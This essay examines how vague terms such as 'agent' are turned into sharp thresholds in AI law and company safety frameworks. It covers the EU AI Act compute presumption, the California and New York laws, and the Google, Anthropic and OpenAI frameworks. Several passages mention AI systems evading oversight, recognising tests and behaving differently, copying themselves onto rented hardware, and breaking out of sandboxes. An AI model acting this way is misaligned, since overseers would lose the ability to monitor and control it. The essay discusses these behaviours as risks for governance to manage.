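When a rule treats systems on either side of a line very differently, the line's exact position matters more than it should. Suppose every system above M500 needs 1,000 hours of safety testing and the others need none. The maker of M501 could avoid all 1,000 hours by removing one small ability. If the requirement instead rose evenly from nothing at M300 to 1,000 hours at M700, each step would add two and a half hours, and hardly anyone would dispute a single step. The edges of the grey zone are vague too, but on a gradual scale a small error about where it begins changes the requirement by only a few hours.

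Graded responses suit things that come in amounts, such as testing, insurance, spending limits and how often a person checks the work, but not choices between yes and no. For example, a company either publishes a model's weights for anyone to copy or it doesn't, and once it has, it can't take them back.

A graded scale can also lead to the self-torturer's mistake. If each increase in agency only makes the next test slightly longer, a company can keep increasing agency, running longer tests each time, and never reach a point where it has to stop. Such a scale may still need a fixed limit somewhere, and the exact position of that limit will again be arbitrary.

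### Uncertainty and vagueness call for different caution

An official may hesitate over M500 because she lacks information, or because she has all the information and M500 is a borderline case. Suppose that letting a system move money without approval is worth $20 million, but would cause $100 million of damage if the system is an agent and none if it isn't. If M500 is either definitely an agent or definitely not, and the two are equally likely, the expected damage is $50 million and she should refuse. But she should also investigate, because a perfect test would give her a 50% chance of gaining $20 million, which makes it worth up to $10 million to her.

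Now suppose she knows everything about M500, including that it is halfway between the clear cases and would certainly do $50 million of damage. She should refuse again, but she would gain nothing from a test or from waiting for one, so all she can do is decide.

Uncertainty and vagueness differ even more when the worst outcome is irreversible. A 50% chance that a system could kill everyone is far worse than the certainty that it could do moderate harm, even if someone describes both as "50% dangerous". Uncertainty about the first critical try therefore calls for more caution than the vagueness of "agent" does.

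Epistemicists may resist this contrast, since they think vagueness is a form of ignorance. *Shifty morals* extends their theory to the word "wrong", which would mean that a borderline wrong act is either wrong or not, though nobody can tell which. Someone who accepts this might think that doing such an act means risking wrongdoing. But the official can estimate the damage M500 would do without finding any hidden boundary of "agent".

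### Theories of vagueness in AI policy

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish similarly between normative uncertainty, which a system or its designers could reduce by learning more, and normative indeterminacy, where no agreed standard exists to be learned. They then argue that the main camps in AI policy have each adopted, without reflecting on it, one theory of vagueness:

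| Theory of vagueness | Approach to AI policy | What its supporters rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism: a sharp boundary exists, though we may not know it | Find the correct ranking of options, as in research on aligning AI with human values | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour |
| Ontic incomparabilism: nothing in the world favours one boundary over another | Respect many values that no single scheme can rank | Refusal, such as rejecting facial recognition outright |
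| Semantic indeterminism: a community's use of a word fixes its boundary | Accept that terms such as "fairness" are fuzzy and work with agreed definitions | Measuring whether outcomes are equitable |

Dobbe and colleagues think each approach is incomplete. Preferences are hard to learn where behaviour is hard to observe, or where observing it would mean surveillance. Refusal alone may not lead to anything better. Official definitions of fairness don't settle whose definition to use. They recommend that developers combine all these kinds of feedback, give affected people ways to object throughout a system's development, and keep open the option of not building the system.

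The theories of vagueness match the camps only loosely. In Dobbe and colleagues' description of epistemicism, more information may help reveal where the boundary is, but Williamson's margin-for-error argument implies almost the opposite. A researcher who hopes to learn people's preferences from data treats those preferences as an ordinary unknown, like the number of people in a hall, and doesn't need a theory of vagueness.

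Epistemicism also does not imply that we can always rank two options. It may be false that a career in law is better than one in music, false that it is worse, and false that they are exactly equal. Those are three definite answers, so someone who believes in sharp boundaries can accept all of them.

The link between incomparable values and refusal is also weak. If nothing favours one boundary over another, nothing favours a boundary at zero. People with very different values often accept a compromise, and many who refuse a technology do so because they think it is plainly harmful, not because they think values can't be ranked.

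The fairness dispute mostly concerns which definition to use. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified for a job, and 20 of 100 in another. A program that selects exactly the qualified applicants gives every qualified person the same chance, but selects 50% of one group and 20% of the other. It is fair on one exact definition and unfair on another. Neither verdict is borderline, and more precise wording wouldn't settle which definition matters.

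Dobbe and colleagues use "vagueness" to cover all these problems, which hides how their solutions differ. Missing information calls for research, a choice between exact definitions calls for an argument about purposes, and a true borderline case calls for a stipulation. Their insistence on letting people object is especially useful for stipulations, because whoever draws a line inside the grey zone has so much freedom in placing it. If the maker of M650 proposes a line at M660, its competitors and the people its systems affect are most likely to notice why it chose that point.

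## Lines in AI law and in company safety rules

Legislators and AI companies have already drawn lines of this kind. Most concern the harm a capable system could do and depend little on the word "agent". Some are set at an exact number of arithmetic operations, while others depend on company staff judging that they can't rule out a danger.

### A presumption in European law

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", but both the definition of that risk and the legal test for it are vague. The official guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), describe it as a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. The test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced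 models.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the total used in training is the model's "training compute".

The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act provides for both cases. A company whose model is over the line can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument (EY, 2025). The company bears the burden of proof, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model under the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent,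 either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

A model trained with 0.99 × 10^25 operations barely differs from one trained with 1.01 × 10^25, and the Act does not imply otherwise. The threshold determines only who has to make the case first. The maker of the larger model must notify the Commission within two weeks and would then have to show that the presumption is wrong, while the Commission would have to make the case against the smaller model.

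The guidelines treat a lower number in the same way, using 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes an example of a model that passes that figure and can generate text but is competent only at transcribing speech. The Commission says that this model isn't general-purpose. A stipulated line for a vague term ought to work this way, leaving clear non-cases outside the category whatever the count. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

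### Higher lines in American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold ten times higher than the European one, at 10^26 operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two figures. The tenfold difference is small for the largest companies. A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second would pass the European threshold after about 28 hours and the Californian one after eleven and a half days.

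The revenue line spares smaller companies duties they may be unable to afford. It does not measure how dangerous a model is, since a developer with $499 million in revenue can train the same model as one with $501 million, but that is no objection to a line with this purpose. A fairer objection is that a small company with a very dangerous model escapes the heaviest duties.

California's compute line is more rigid than the European one. A developer above 10^26 operations can't avoid the law by arguing that its model is harmless, and officials can't extend the law to a dangerous model that used half as much. This makes the law simpler to apply, but the exact position of the line matters more.

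### Whether compute is the right thing to count

Critics of these laws object that compute is only loosely related to what a model can do. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, concedes much of this, calling the threshold "initial" and saying that later changes should reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one trained with 10^25 operations would need only about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, far below the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

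A line based on training compute can't mark the point where a system becomes an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's financial adviser has the same training compute whether it can only recommend trades or can carry them out. At best, such a line would pick out the models that could become capable agents.

The best defence of using compute as a threshold is that companies can measure it early. The Commission's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, describe it as "straightforward for providers to estimate". A company plans its compute before it begins training, and Orrick notes that the duty to notify may arise before training ends. Companies can't test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. Even then, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, but it can't change how much compute was used to train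 it.

Both sides can be right if the number only triggers an examination, and the European Act comes close to using it that way.

### Google's line for situational awareness

Companies' own rules set thresholds by what a model can do rather than by counting operations. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. It adds Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe.

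One of these, the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, seems to be the closest any of the major rules comes to a threshold of agency. It concerns a model's instrumental reasoning, its ability to work out how to achieve a goal. A model reaches the level when this reasoning gives it enough situational awareness and enough skill at evading basic oversight that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

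"Enough", "basic" and "significantly" are all vague. The closing clause makes the level depend on what Google knows as well as on what the model can do, so better tests could take a model off the list even if the model had not changed. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, calls the definition "notably vague" and criticises Google for not explaining which tests would decide the matter. The reviewer nevertheless welcomes the earlier warning that the new levels provide.

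Reaching the level has mild consequences. Google periodically assesses the remaining risk and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. It may also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations. An "appropriate governance function" within Google approves deployments. The GovAI reviewer objects that Google doesn't explain who this is, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

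Google's first framework, in 2024, had a more concrete line. The forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* quotes its "Autonomy level 1", which a model reached if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Testers could set that as a task. Version 3.1 has no autonomy domain. In the previous version, from September 2025, Google's levels for instrumental reasoning were "exploratory and intended for illustration only", with no criteria for accepting risk. Version 3.1 has such criteria, so reaching a level now has consequences, but the levels are still loosely worded.

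The looser line still has some merit. A model that can already pay for its own copies has gone a long way towards escaping control, and the newer level should apply before a model reaches that point. Concrete tests often detect a danger late, because the dangerous act itself is the easiest thing to observe.

### Lines for the speed of AI research

Google and Anthropic both set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI development. Google's lower threshold applies to a model that has already been used to accelerate AI development, so that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Its upper threshold applies to a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses a number instead of "substantially", setting its threshold at a sustained doubling of the pace of progress,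 or two years' worth of progress in one year.

A number doesn't remove the vagueness, because "sustained" has borderline cases. If the pace doubles for one month and then falls back, the year's progress rises by only about 8%. But a company that waits for six months of evidence at the doubled pace will have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace by then.

The size of a speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR's estimate of a rough doubling at Anthropic is relative to the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in that period was already 1.5 times as fast as in earlier years, the same estimate would be a roughly threefold speed-up over the earlier pace.

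METR's plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can tell from it whether the pace has doubled, however exact the line at two may be. The outcome therefore depends much more on the company's rule for doubtful cases than on the number. This estimate puts the company over the line if it treats the line as crossed unless the evidence rules that out, but not if it requires evidence that the line has been crossed.

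### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is that it can find and build working attacks on previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. This second condition is close to a definition of agency, restricted to one field.

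In 2026 the company moved through the two thresholds in stages:

| Date | OpenAI's judgement or action |
|---|---|
| February | Treats a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution |
| 7 August | Concludes that it "cannot rule out" Critical for its coming model Astra, and pauses internal work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Announces that it paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned run |
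| 28 August | Restarts the large run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Names Astra as its first Critical model |
| 3 September | Releases it as GPT-6 Astra, with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities |
| By 27 October | Releases GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model that is also Critical |

Evidence led OpenAI to move from "cannot rule out" to "Critical" in 25 days. Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the material had been in the model's training data. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and Astra found and used two unknown flaws during that test. In sessions led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

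That is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't obviously amount to "many" critical systems. OpenAI's announcement also paraphrases the condition "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs a person's help twice in a long attack would meet the paraphrase but might not meet the original. Both readings make it easier to call the model Critical, so they make the company more careful. With another model, the same freedom of interpretation could make the company less careful.

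Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) notes that, at this level, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In practice, the company slowed down while it was unsure whether Astra was Critical. By the time it declared that Astra was, it also judged the safeguards sufficient for release, so the declaration did not cause a halt. A critic could say that the threshold had become a label rather than a barrier. OpenAI could answer that the framework always made further work conditional on safeguards, and that it had spent the preceding weeks building them.

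### "Cannot rule out" as a rule for doubtful cases

Companies were deciding doubtful cases this way before Astra. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that in 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, its AI Safety Level 3, because the model might be able to help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had passed the threshold.

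The phrase "cannot rule out" reverses the burden of proof. Under a rule that restricts only models shown to be dangerous, a company that runs weak tests gets more freedom, because those tests won't show danger. If the rule instead restricts models whose danger the company "cannot rule out", weak tests leave the restrictions in place, so the company has a reason to improve its tests.

A row of models from M0 to M1000 shows how better tests move the practical line. Suppose that a dangerous ability begins at M500 and that tests can place a model only to within 50 places. The company then can't rule out the ability in M450 or any later model, so restrictions begin 50 places early. If better tests place models to within 20, restrictions begin at M480. The ability still begins at M500, but the company can leave 30 more models unrestricted because it knows more precisely where each one falls. The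 early start, like Williamson's margin for error, comes from imprecise knowledge.

This explanation works when the problem is ignorance, as it mostly was with Astra, where further tests reduced it. But in a true borderline case, "many critical systems" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply to what a model can attack, so no further test will rule out Critical and the model stays restricted indefinitely. This holds on all the main theories of vagueness.

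The drawback is that "rule out" is itself vague. Hardly anything is impossible, so a company has to decide what chance is small enough to ignore. A model with a 5% chance of being Critical would be restricted under a 1% limit but not under a 10% limit. Neither Google nor OpenAI gives such a figure in these documents. The vagueness also allows a new heap argument, since it seems that a company that has cleared one model should also clear another that differs very little from it.

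Developers can limit the damage from a vague threshold by matching their response to how uncertain they are. Google's situational awareness level mostly triggers an assessment, so applying it to too many models does little harm. Pausing training unnecessarily does much more. OpenAI applies a version of the rule with a time limit, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. They don't have to decide whether the agent has broken out before pausing, and the pause can end as soon as someone finds out.

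### When the line moves

A company that writes its own limits can rewrite them when a model comes close to them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold. OpenAI said the reason was that more capable models create risks inside the company during training and testing, before any release. The changes it described in August added duties, which matters more than the bad look of the timing. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but after 7 August it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It estimated that this would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The definition of Critical stayed the same, and in October the company still applied the April 2025 version.

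Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In exchange, it committed to publishing regular Risk Reports and to outside review of them under certain conditions. The GovAI reviewer recommends these reports to Google as a model.

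That change comes from competition, not from vague words or small steps. A company that stops alone may lose ground to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. Even when a limit is in exactly the right place, the fact that everyone else has passed it can be a good argument for abandoning it, though every company can use that argument at once.

Google's framework has a similar loophole. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider that other public models are equally capable and less well protected, so its own release adds little risk. Each such judgement can be correct. But if every release may add up to 5% to the risk from models already available, the total risk can reach about 2.7 times its original level after 20 releases without anyone breaking the rule. The same mistake let van Meegeren's later forgeries pass. Google avoids it when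 defining its levels of misuse, because there it compares against a world without generative AI. It could use that fixed baseline for accepting risk as well.

Google can also move its alert thresholds, which it sets a little below its critical levels as an early warning. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level, Google may reset the threshold. This is sensible when the alert goes off too easily, but outsiders can't tell it apart from weakening an alert that works unless Google publishes the old threshold, the new one and its reasons.

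In a post of 30 November 2026, reported in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, and its president, Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Under rules settled in advance, developers would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. The first limit would concern whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does. Because permission would depend on the safeguards, developers could not justify passing a limit by arguing that the next model is hardly any stronger than the last.

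OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. Perplexity is probably a better measure of ability than compute, but regulators would find compute easier to check.

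### How the lines stand up to the two inferences

A critic who argues from gradual change could say that nothing special happens at 10^25 operations, and the European legislators could agree. They needed a point at which companies must start to explain themselves, and they could set one whether or not models change abruptly there. The critic's argument is weaker against OpenAI's Critical threshold, which is defined by what a model can do. A model that can break into well-defended systems by itself is dangerous however small the last improvement was.

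The charge of arbitrariness has more force against some of these lines than others. The European figure could have been 2 × 10^25, but a badly placed number does limited harm there because harmless models above it can be exempted and dangerous ones below it can be added. California's law has no such correction, so it would not cover a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. Google's situational awareness level is the hardest to assess. It addresses the right danger and starts early enough to be useful, but an outsider who suspected that Google had misapplied it would have no test result or number to cite. Google could fix most of that problem, without making the definition more exact, by publishing the tests before running them on a model and letting someone outside the company see the results.
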